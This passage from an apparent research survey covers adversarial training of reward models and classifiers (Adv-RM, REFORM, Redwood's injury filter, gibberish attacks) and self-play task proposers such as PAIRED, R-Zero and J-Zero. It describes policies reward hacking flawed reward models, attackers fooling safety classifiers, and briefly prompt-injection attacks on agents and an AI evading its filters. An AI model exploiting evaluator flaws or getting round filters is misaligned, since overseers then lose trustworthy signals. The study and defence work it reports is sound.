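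| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Overlong training, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

The four human judges rated 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. With so few pairs, their figures could be off by several points, but the gap between the two attacks is too large to be chance. The judges disagree most about Llama-Nemotron 70B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too, which would be a problem for any company that used one as its labeller.

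Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long responses with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a company has to search its own model for flaws rather than rely on a published list of flaws in others.

In the synthetic setting, disagreement between reward models was strongly correlated with lower quality for adversarial responses (−0.70) but barely correlated with quality for ordinary ones (−0.05). Slight disagreement about an ordinary answer is mostly noise, while wide disagreement usually means the answer is bad. Some earlier methods subtract disagreement from the reward throughout policy training. Judging by these figures, that penalty adds noise to the rewards of ordinary answers, which make up most of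 training.

Retraining on the adversarial pairs made the reward models harder to exploit. Bukharin and colleagues report that policy training could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking began, and two to three times as many in the experiments with real preference data. In the synthetic setting, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better. A company that knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, but companies usually don't know, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the policy's quality starts to fall.

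Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the total compute for a model with 8 billion parameters, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Performance peaked at around 1,000 pairs and fell as more were added, perhaps because the attacker's responses were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

### Labels that nobody collected

When two reward models disagree widely about a response, at least one of them must be wrong. Adv-RM always treats the higher score as the mistake. In the synthetic setting this was almost always right, since the larger model agreed with at least 99% of the assumed labels. For the three leading reward models, people agreed with 100%, 83% and 79% of the assumed labels. If 79% of 1,000 training pairs were right, about 210 would teach the reward model a preference that people don't share, though some of those would be ties, which do less harm. The human judges did not check the pairs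 used in training, so the error rate of those pairs on real data is unknown.

Random errors in 1,000 pairs would partly cancel out, but systematic ones would not. Suppose R₂ underrates short answers and R₁ rates them correctly. The attacker would receive a high reward for short, correct answers, Adv-RM would label them as worse than ordinary ones, and the new reward model would learn R₂'s bias. If both models overrate flattery, the attacker receives little reward for flattering answers, so they never reach the training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss errors that all its reward models share. Amodei and colleagues had warned earlier that several reward functions may wrongly reward the same bad behaviour.

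Any two reward models the company trains would learn from the same 1,000 comparisons, so they are especially likely to share errors. A reward model trained by someone else on different data would make a better R₂. The company could also use 100 of its comparisons to check the assumed labels on responses that pass the filter. If people agreed with 95 of those labels, the company could reasonably use the rest unchecked. If they agreed with only 70, it should pay for labels or leave the unchecked pairs out.

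In some tasks, the sampler can get the correct answer without asking anyone. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator changes a correct reasoning step to make it wrong, and a reward model that judges each step has to spot the error. The rewards for both depend on whether the changed step is valid, so the generator gains nothing from a change that leaves the step correct. This requires an independent way to check a step, which the company doesn't have for most conversations.

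### Good answers with low scores

Adv-RM looks only for responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model can also underrate good responses, and training then steers the policy away from them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for both kinds of error.

REFORM starts from pairs of answers that people have already labelled. To find an answer the reward model underrates, it takes a policy trained on people's preferences, which should write good answers, and uses the reward model's scores to steer it towards wording that scores badly. If the new answer scores below the one people rejected, REFORM adds it to the training data as the better of the two. To find an overrated answer, it trains a policy on the reversed preferences and steers it towards wording that scores well. If the new answer scores above the one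 people preferred, REFORM adds it as the worse of the two. A fluency term keeps the text readable.

The method applies this search to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, although most samplers avoid examples the learner already gets right. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The reward model also ranks these pairs with high confidence, so an error on a close variant is easy to recognise.

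REFORM added 10% to the training data. On two sets of safety preferences, the new reward models were generally more robust when another model padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but they did slightly worse when it put harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each set had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance.

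The labels here are also assumptions, since they depend on the first policy writing good answers and the second writing bad ones, even while the reward model steers both towards unusual wording. Language models checked a sample of the results, but people did not, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding human labels where the budget allows. Still, using both directions probably makes the training data more balanced, because REFORM includes good unusual responses as well as bad ones. In Adv-RM, the unusual response is always the worse of a pair, which could teach a reward model to mark down anything unusual.

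### One attack at a time

After two rounds, Adv-RM's attacker could no longer find responses that fooled the new reward model. But each round used the same kind of attacker with the same reward, so this is little evidence that the model would resist other attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their models against any of the standard attacks.

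Tamber and colleagues study reward models together with retrievers, which find passages for a search query, and rerankers, which put those passages in order. All three score texts, so all three can mistakenly score an altered bad text above a good one. The researchers trained models against one kind of alteration and tested them against others. The table gives the success rate of each attack on their reward models, in percent. Each of the first three attacks succeeds when an altered version of a rejected response outscores the response people preferred. The last succeeds when adding an irrelevant sentence to a good response raises its score.

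| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on simple edits | Trained on added sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3 | 67.0 | 85.0 | 62.7 |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 64.7 |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 99.3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| An added irrelevant sentence | 2.33 | 1.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The combined training covered the first, second and fourth attacks, along with small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. It gave the best protection overall. The third attack, which it did not cover, still succeeded 97% of the time but took an average of 83 rounds of edits instead of 49. For rerankers, stronger training against simple edits was associated with weaker protection against added sentences.

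The success rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each. They found that shorter searches make models look much safer than they are. So when an attack stops working, the errors may be gone, or the search may have been too short to find them.

Even partial protection helped in policy training. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with an ordinary reward model and with two that had the combined training, then used a language model to judge the results. With the stronger of two penalties for drifting from the starting model, the judge preferred the policy trained with the moderately hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With the weaker penalty, it preferred them in 46.3% and 42.6%, respectively. These gains are small but statistically significant,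 and the policies trained with the hardened reward models also drifted less.

### Gibberish with top scores

All these attackers write more or less readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers without that restriction. Its main target was the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better response. For each of 100 prompts, it compared eight nonsense responses with an answer from GPT-5. In two versions of the experiment, 97.6% and 100% of the nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answer. Their average scores were 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5. For a second reward model, built on a different language model, the shares that outscored GPT-5 were 97.9% and 92.9%.

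Random gibberish scored −3.4 on average, and none of it beat GPT-5. The reward model was right about nearly all nonsense, so a test with random examples would have missed its errors. They appeared only when a trained attacker searched for them. High accuracy on realistic pairs doesn't rule out such errors, because it is measured only on the kinds of examples for which the reward model had human guidance.

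The danger in practice depends on whether a policy would reach such text. Zhang and colleagues trained their attackers without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.1, a lead of 26 points over GPT-5's answer would offset the penalty for a rise of about 260 in a response's log-probability. Over 2,000 tokens, that lets each token become only about 14% more likely on average. Turning readable answers into gibberish takes much larger changes, so a policy trained with this penalty would probably never produce it, though one trained with a much weaker penalty, or none, might.

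The company could also refuse to reward any response that a separate language model finds extremely improbable. This would catch most gibberish with little effort, but not fluent answers that are wrong or flattering. Zhang and colleagues leave defences, including training on the nonsense itself, to future work. They did not attack reward models trained with Adv-RM or the combined training, so how well those models would resist the attack is unknown.

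### Attackers and defenders that keep adapting

If a fixed defence fails against a new attack, both sides could keep training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model called the Hacker writes responses to exploit a reward model, and a second model, the Auditor, tries to recognise the exploits. The Hacker maximises

average of [R + λ log A] − β × KL(Hacker ‖ starting model)

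R is the reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response deserves that score. With λ at 1, a response loses 0.7 points if A is 50% and 4.6 points if A is 1%. The Hacker is therefore rewarded for finding exploits that the Auditor can't yet recognise. The KL term keeps the Hacker's responses close to ordinary language, unlike those in the gibberish experiments.

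*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other in this way, they may converge on errors they share. The survey recommends tying the process to human preferences from outside the loop, or keeping the competition rigorous. For the company, that would mean saving some of its comparisons for the later rounds.

The policy can also serve as the attacker, since training already pushes it towards high scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the policy's responses during training, especially those that training is making more likely, and describes any new form of reward hacking it finds. A judge then penalises later responses that fit the description. This avoids training a separate attacker and focuses on errors the policy actually exploits.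 But the penalty comes only after the policy starts exploiting the error, and it depends on the language model detecting the error.

### Redwood's injury classifier

For some systems, even one failure may be unacceptable. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) tested whether adversarial training could make failures extremely rare.

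"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence described or implied a new injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The goal was to train the classifier to never let an injury through.

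The first classifier trained on 166,210 examples from fan fiction, about 10% of which contained an injury. The researchers then attacked it in three ways. The table shows how many training examples each attack produced and what share of them contained an injury according to human labellers.

| Attack | Training examples | Judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors write examples by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
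| GPT-3 paraphrases those examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewrite examples with software help | 4,904 | 62% |

The software showed contractors which words most affected the classifier and suggested replacements. Contractors submitted an example only when the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of being injurious and they believed it was injurious. Yet the labellers agreed with them about fewer than half of the handwritten examples. If Redwood had assumed the labels, as Adv-RM does, many of them would have been wrong. Some disagreements were presumably labelling errors, but the contractors also tended to write borderline cases.

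Redwood deliberately let contractors write sentences that the story model would almost never produce, as long as the text was coherent English. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a powerful misaligned system might one day try to get around its filters, and rare weaknesses would then matter as much as common ones.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. With the software, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes, respectively. The software cut the time by somewhat less than half. An earlier trial with one contractor had suggested a tenfold gain.

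On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Redwood collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. Most of the reliability came from a strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, including a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers hardly noticed, preferring the filtered sentences 49% of the time. With this threshold, even the first classifier cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%. The last one reached 0.002%, a difference well within the margin of error.

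These results don't rule out an improvement. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.003% from one of 0.002% would take around three million labelled sentences from each system. Importance weights can reduce the number of labels needed to measure rare failures, but only if the sampler's probability of picking each example is known. Nobody knows how likely a contractor was to write a particular sentence, so the successful attacks can't be turned into a failure rate.

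### What remained unfixed

Daniel Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, wrote that Redwood's first announcement of the project had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, so the filter would have let it through.

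The classifier had not learnt its adversarial examples. At a normal threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the software-assisted examples held back for validation as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in about two thirds of them. It had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler thinks it was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. A larger model might have done better, so the experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

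Ziegler also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted examples. A classifier could learn to flag text that looks like a contractor's work without getting better at recognising injuries. That would explain why the experiment found that contractors needed longer to fool the classifier, while its failures on ordinary stories stayed the same. The results of Tamber and colleagues fit this explanation, since their reward models also improved most against the attacks they had trained on.

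The incentives pushed contractors towards borderline cases. They were told to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping the injury, and the easiest way was to make the injury barely detectable. In one typical example, a character only hints that the person she is talking to slit someone's throat the day before. Ziegler would instead reward contractors for the most blatant injuries the classifier misses, and would retrain it after many small batches so that no trick worked for long. He would also choose a task on which a model fails only if it is capable of something harmful. The injury classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the catastrophes that worry him most, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre that runs it, require skill.

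Frequent retraining is hard when human attackers need half an hour for each success. Redwood had tried to train a language model as an attacker and failed, partly because no program could determine whether a sentence contained an injury. Adv-RM's attacker succeeded three years later by using a second reward model for that judgement, but it inherited that model's errors. Laboratories now train automated attackers to harden agents that the public already uses. OpenAI has trained one against its browser agent, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes another. These attackers test whether instructions hidden in a web page or message can take control of an agent. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI thinks this problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

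## What happens when a task proposer and a policy are trained together?

Suppose the company trains a proposer to write math problems that its assistant gets wrong, much as Adv-RM trains an attacker to fool a reward model. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the assistant's solve rate. This reward is highest for problems that nobody can solve, such as those with a wrong answer key, but the assistant learns nothing from them.

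*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested a hostile proposer of this kind in mazes. The proposer placed the walls, the goal and the starting point so that an agent would score as low as possible, which it could do by walling off the goal. Agents trained this way learnt to solve mazes only about as long as agents trained on random mazes could. In another test, the proposer pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers let it push as hard as the robot could, the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there.

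The damage can be milder with language models. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer trained to write questions for a policy that answers them by searching Wikipedia. When the proposer's reward was 1 − s, the policy failed all five attempts on 84% of the valid questions, compared with 44% when the reward peaked at a solve rate of one half. Yet the policy's final accuracy with the 1 − s reward was 36.0%, only 1.6 points lower than with the other reward. The system discards malformed questions and those that give away the answer, and enough of the remaining questions were useful.

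### Tasks the proposer has already done

One way to avoid impossible tasks is to make the proposer carry out each task first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. If the environment allows a reset, Bob starts where Alice started and has to reach the state where Alice stopped. If actions are reversible, Bob instead starts from Alice's final state and has to restore the original one. The rewards are

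Bob: −γ × t_B

Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the time limit minus t_A. With a limit of 30 steps and γ at 1, Alice earns 30 − 2t_A for a task that Bob can't do. She earns 20 if the task took her 5 steps and 6 if it took her 12, so she earns most from the simplest task that Bob fails.

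Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small, deterministic environments, training can settle only when Bob, the policy, takes the shortest route between any two states. If Alice, the proposer, were still earning reward on some task, Bob would be slower than her at it and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, she could earn reward by setting it. The argument assumes that each policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

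In a test on a hallway with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but held Bob back later, because Bob never had to make a long walk. A trained Alice set longer and longer walks, and Bob then learnt about as well as an agent that earned a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions. In a harder maze with a light switch and a locked door, Bob needed far fewer attempts at the target task than an agent that trained only on that task, although this count excludes the time Bob spent on Alice's tasks.

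### Goals the policy sometimes reaches

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, don't ask the proposer to demonstrate anything. Their agent has to reach positions in a space, and they call a position a goal of intermediate difficulty if

0.1 ≤ the policy's success rate on the goal ≤ 0.9

In each round, a generator proposes goals, and the policy practises on them along with some earlier ones. The system labels each goal by whether the policy's success rate on it falls within an intermediate range. The generator then trains as in a GAN, with goals of intermediate difficulty in place of real images, except that the discriminator also trains on goals that were too easy or too hard. These extra examples help because few goals are suitable early on.

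An impossible goal has a success rate of zero, so the generator learns to avoid it. Florensa and colleagues got much the same results with any lower limit on the success rate below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75. The method assumes that a policy that has learnt some goals will sometimes reach nearby ones, which lets the range of goals move outwards. This is reasonable when the goals are positions in a room, but it is less clear what "nearby" means for mathematics problems.

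A policy can also have an intermediate success rate on a task when it has nothing left to learn from it. Suppose the goal of a maze is behind one of two doors, chosen at random, and the policy has time to open only one. The policy will succeed half the time however long it trains, so the maze will always look like good practice.

### Regret

Regret solves this problem because it is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the policy's score on that level. In the two-door maze, the best possible policy also succeeds half the time, so the regret is zero.

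Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly invented level. The method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), estimates it by training a second agent:

regret = second agent's score − learner's score

The proposer and the second agent both earn the regret, and the learner earns its negative. The table shows the result for three levels.

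| Level | Second agent | Learner | Hostile reward (1 − learner's score) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A proposer rewarded for regret chooses the learnable level, whereas a hostile proposer would choose the impossible one. If the agents also lose a little reward for every step they take, regret is highest on the easiest level that the learner fails, because the second agent finishes that level in the fewest steps. Once the learner masters it, the proposer has to find a harder level.

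Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels if the three models reach a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer and the second agent also can't do better by changing together. In a Nash equilibrium, no model can do better by changing alone. If, in addition, success and failure are clearly distinct and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, the learner will succeed on all of them too.

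Either assumption can fail in practice. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and it updates the proposer and the second agent separately. Consider a solvable maze that neither the learner nor the second agent has learnt to solve. Its regret is zero, so the proposer gains nothing by building it, and the second agent gains nothing by learning to solve a maze it never sees. The proposer and second agent would gain only by changing together. Without the second assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the second agent performs poorly.

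PAIRED's regret estimate also brings back some of the original problem. To reduce noise, PAIRED takes the second agent's best score over several attempts and subtracts the learner's average score. In the two-door maze, at least one of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

PAIRED still did clearly better than the alternatives on difficult human-designed mazes. Its agents solved two of these, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with a hostile proposer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. With 50 trials per maze, the lead on Labyrinth is unlikely to be due to chance.

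Many later methods leave out the second agent and estimate regret from the learner's own scores and predictions. Rutherford and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in their tests, such estimates correlated with the learner's success rate but not with regret. As a result, much of the training went to levels the learner had already mastered. Choosing levels by s(1 − s), the variance score described in an earlier section, worked better.

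### Absolute Zero: a program supplies the answer

With language models, the proposer can write its tasks as text or code. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model both writes and solves programming tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) sets out the structure of this kind of training. One round works as follows:

1. The model, acting as proposer, writes a short Python program and an input. For example, the program might add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input might be [1, 2, 3, 4].
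2. A computer runs the program. If it finishes without an error, its output, here 20, becomes the correct answer.
3. A data gate decides whether the task may enter the training data.
4. The model, acting as solver, sees the program and input and predicts the output several times. It earns reward for correct predictions.
5. The proposer earns 1 − s if some attempts succeeded and others failed.

In other tasks, the solver has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits given examples.

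The proposer's reward is the hostile one with the impossible tasks cut out. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it never gets right earns no difficulty reward. This might seem to favour tasks that are barely possible, but eight attempts at such a task usually all fail. The average reward for a task with a true solve rate of s is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸

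This is highest when s is about 0.26. More attempts would move the peak towards harder tasks.

*CompassPlay* used Absolute Zero as its baseline, with a 7-billion-parameter programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Over the last quarter of training, the model averaged 56.9% on three coding benchmarks, up from 46.6% before training. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 47.7%, although all its practice tasks were about programs.

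### R-Zero: the majority supplies the answer

A computer can find a program's output by running it, but it can't get the answer to an ordinary mathematics question this way. In R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues also introduced in 2025, a proposer and a solver start as copies of the same model. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it several times, and the most common answer becomes the label.

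If p is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the proposer earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The proposer's reward is 1 if five of ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine do. The proposer also receives a penalty for repetition, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes. After training the proposer, the system freezes it, collects new questions from it and keeps those with intermediate agreement. The solver then trains on these questions with the majority answers as labels, and the cycle repeats.

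The proposer therefore gets the most reward for questions whose labels are doubtful, since half of the solver's answers contradict them. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. Absolute Zero avoids both problems, but only for tasks whose answers a program can produce.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, tested a version of R-Zero on agents in simulated environments, using the most common final state as the label. The success rate of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 17.1% to 24.3% on household tasks in ALFWorld, and from 7.0% to 24.8% on science tasks in ScienceWorld. The success rate of a 30-billion-parameter version rose from 25.2% to 47.3% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web applications. R-Zero's gains don't always last, and *Questioning the Questions* (2026) identifies invalid and repeated questions as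 two obstacles to sustained improvement.

### Hard questions that need only one passage

A solve rate shows how hard a task is for the solver but not which skills the task exercises. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang et al., 2026) examined this problem in Dr. Zero, a method that trains search agents on generated questions. Many of the questions were supposed to be multi-hop, requiring the solver to combine several passages. In the paper's reproductions with two models, the proposer wrote over 80% of these questions without searching for a second passage. Most of the answers were already in the passage it started from.

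Their replacement reward ignores the solve rate. The proposer receives a chain of linked facts and the passages that support them, and writes a question whose answer is the end of the chain. A copy of the model then calculates the log-probability of the answer in different contexts:

gain = log-probability given all the passages − highest log-probability given any shortcut

The shortcuts include answering with no passages, with only one passage, or with the results of a single search. If the answer's average log-probability per token is −0.2 with all the passages and −1.5 with the best shortcut, the gain is the difference, 1.3. If one passage alone also gives −0.2, the proposer gets no reward for the gain.

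Across five models, the new method scored 1.7 to 9.5 points higher than Dr. Zero on multi-hop benchmarks. Each proposer update was also at least seven times as fast, because the solver didn't have to attempt the questions. The chains of facts may account for part of the improvement, since Dr. Zero's proposer had to find its own.

### Tasks without a checker

Most of the tasks the company's assistant does have no correct answer that a program could check or a vote could determine, so a proposer for these tasks needs another way to measure how well the policy has done.

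eva (Ye et al., 2024) uses a reward model to choose prompts for preference training. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. eva favours prompts with a large gap between the best and worst scores, and a language model writes new variations of them. The policy then trains on preferences between its responses to the new prompts. The gap resembles regret because the best response shows what the policy can already achieve on that prompt. But a gap can also arise because the reward model overrates one of the responses, and eva would then produce more variations of that prompt.

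*G-Zero* (2026) needs no judge. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and is rewarded for how much the hint changes the policy's answer. But a hint can change an answer without improving it. Very long hints also change the answer, so the method penalises length. It also penalises repeated questions.

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, give the judge information that the solver lacks. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it, such as a summary or a plan. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the same article and writes a list of criteria for a good response. The solver sees only the task and has to find the material by searching. Its score, g, is the share of the criteria that it meets, and the proposer earns

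1 − 2 × |average g − ½|

If the solver's responses meet 4 of 8 criteria on average, the proposer earns 1. If they meet 6, it earns 0.5. This formula works less well for such scores than for right-or-wrong answers. A solve rate of one half means that some attempts succeeded and others failed, but an average score of one half can also mean that every response met exactly half of the criteria, and GRPO has nothing to learn from when all the scores are equal. *Evolve on Graph* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding the proposer according to how much the solver's scores vary.

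SCOPE still performs well on eight open-ended benchmarks. The table compares it with GRPO training that uses the same judge and about 9,000 prompts from existing datasets.

| Model | Before training | Existing prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

The method needs a check that each task concerns its source article, because without one the proposer drifted towards generic tasks. It also needs a length penalty. The judge tended to score long responses higher, so without the penalty the solver's responses kept getting longer.

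A frozen judge may eventually stop noticing differences between good responses. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge is a reward model, and its new training pairs come with an assumed order, based on how the responses came about:

- The solver's response to a task ranks above the proposer's own response, because only the solver has trained to answer.
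- A response built up from the solver's answers to smaller parts of the task ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

J-Zero gives its proposer a higher reward when the judge scores the solver lower. This is the hostile reward again, with a repetition penalty and a format check added. The system compensates by training the solver only on the tasks where its scores vary most. An impossible task on which every response scores badly would get the proposer a high reward, but the solver would rarely train on it.

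Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It beat the rival methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero declined after two. The assumed orders can be wrong for individual pairs, since dividing a task into parts can produce a disjointed answer. J-Zero also starts from an existing reward model rather than learning to judge quality from scratch.

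### Does training the proposer help?

All of this assumes that the proposer has to learn. A simple control is to train the solver as usual but omit the proposer's own updates. The table shows three such experiments, with scores in percent.

| Experiment | Before training | Without proposer updates | With proposer updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CompassPlay*: Absolute Zero, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
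| *CompassPlay*: Absolute Zero, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Luo and colleagues: seven question-answering benchmarks | 21.8 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
| Sun and colleagues: WebQSP | 34.8 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| Sun and colleagues: CWQ (multi-hop) | 16.1 | 36.2 | 50.6 |

In four of the five rows, most of the gain comes without training the proposer, as does more than half of the gain on CWQ. For Absolute Zero, training the proposer adds about two points on coding and nothing on mathematics, although the control was run only once.

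The experiment by Luo and colleagues isolates the effect of training the proposer most clearly, because the proposer and solver are separate models and the proposer in the control never changes. Training the solver with that fixed proposer produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. Training the proposer as well added 1.3 points on the three general benchmarks and 6.9 on the four multi-hop ones, partly because its questions got better. The share of valid questions rose from 28% to 42%, and the share that gave away the answer fell from 21% to 2%. Among the valid questions, the share that needed more than one step rose from 28% to 45%.

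A frozen proposer has to be competent from the start. The one in that comparison had already been trained to follow instructions. When Luo and colleagues tried a smaller one, with 3 billion parameters and no such training, the solver got worse as low-quality questions accumulated.

The other experiments are harder to interpret because the proposer and solver share parameters. Leaving out the proposer's updates doesn't freeze the proposer, because the solver's updates still change it. Leaving them out also removes practice that may help the solver directly. Sun and colleagues' proposer has to explore a database of linked facts before it writes a question, much as the solver does to answer one. When they trained only the proposer, accuracy on CWQ rose from 16.1% to 46.4%, higher than when they trained only the solver. Much of the 14-point difference on CWQ could therefore come from extra practice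 at exploring the database rather than from better questions.

Researchers can separate the two effects by collecting questions from different proposers and training a fresh solver on each set. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) does this and finds that questions from proposers trained by self-play are more useful than those from untrained ones. Questions from a model trained only to answer search questions were slightly less useful than those from the untrained baseline.

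A frozen proposer may also fall behind as the solver improves. In SCOPE, training with a frozen proposer stopped helping after the first of three rounds. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on CWQ began to fall after 80 of 140 steps when the proposer was frozen, even though the solver kept improving on its practice questions. Short experiments could therefore understate the value of training the proposer.

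The quality of the checker can matter more than whether the proposer learns. Liu and colleagues compared R-Zero, which trains its proposer and checks answers by majority vote, with Self-Challenging, whose frozen proposer writes each task together with a program that checks it. On ALFWorld, Self-Challenging reached 66.4% and R-Zero reached 24.3%. Their own method, Explorer-Zero, trains a proposer that, like Alice, carries out each task before setting it. On ScienceWorld, Explorer-Zero scored 24.7% when the solver earned reward only for completing the whole task, compared with 35.7% for Self-Challenging. It scored higher, at 42.9%, only when the proposer also recorded intermediate steps and the solver earned partial credit for them. The company would probably do better to work first on checking the tasks, and then to train the proposer only if a trained one beats a frozen one that uses the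 same checks.

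## Why do trained proposers collapse, and what prevents it?

Self-play often improves a model for a few rounds and then makes it worse. *Questioning the Questions* reports a ten-round run of R-Zero, which uses the solver's majority answer as the label. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Its average peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 34.6% after ten.

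*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes two risks: the proposer may write invalid or uninformative problems, and the solver may overspecialise in a narrow range. R-Zero's questions had both faults, and some of its labels were also wrong.

### Questions with no right answer

The researchers randomly sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of the first five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they were valid. A question is invalid if it has no single, checkable answer. For example, it might ask for an even prime greater than 2, or for the sides of a triangle given only their sum. In a larger collection of 1,317 invalid questions, 29% contradicted themselves, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% left out necessary information.

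The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions on which 30 to 80% of the solver's answers agree, lowered the round-five share further, to 27.64%.

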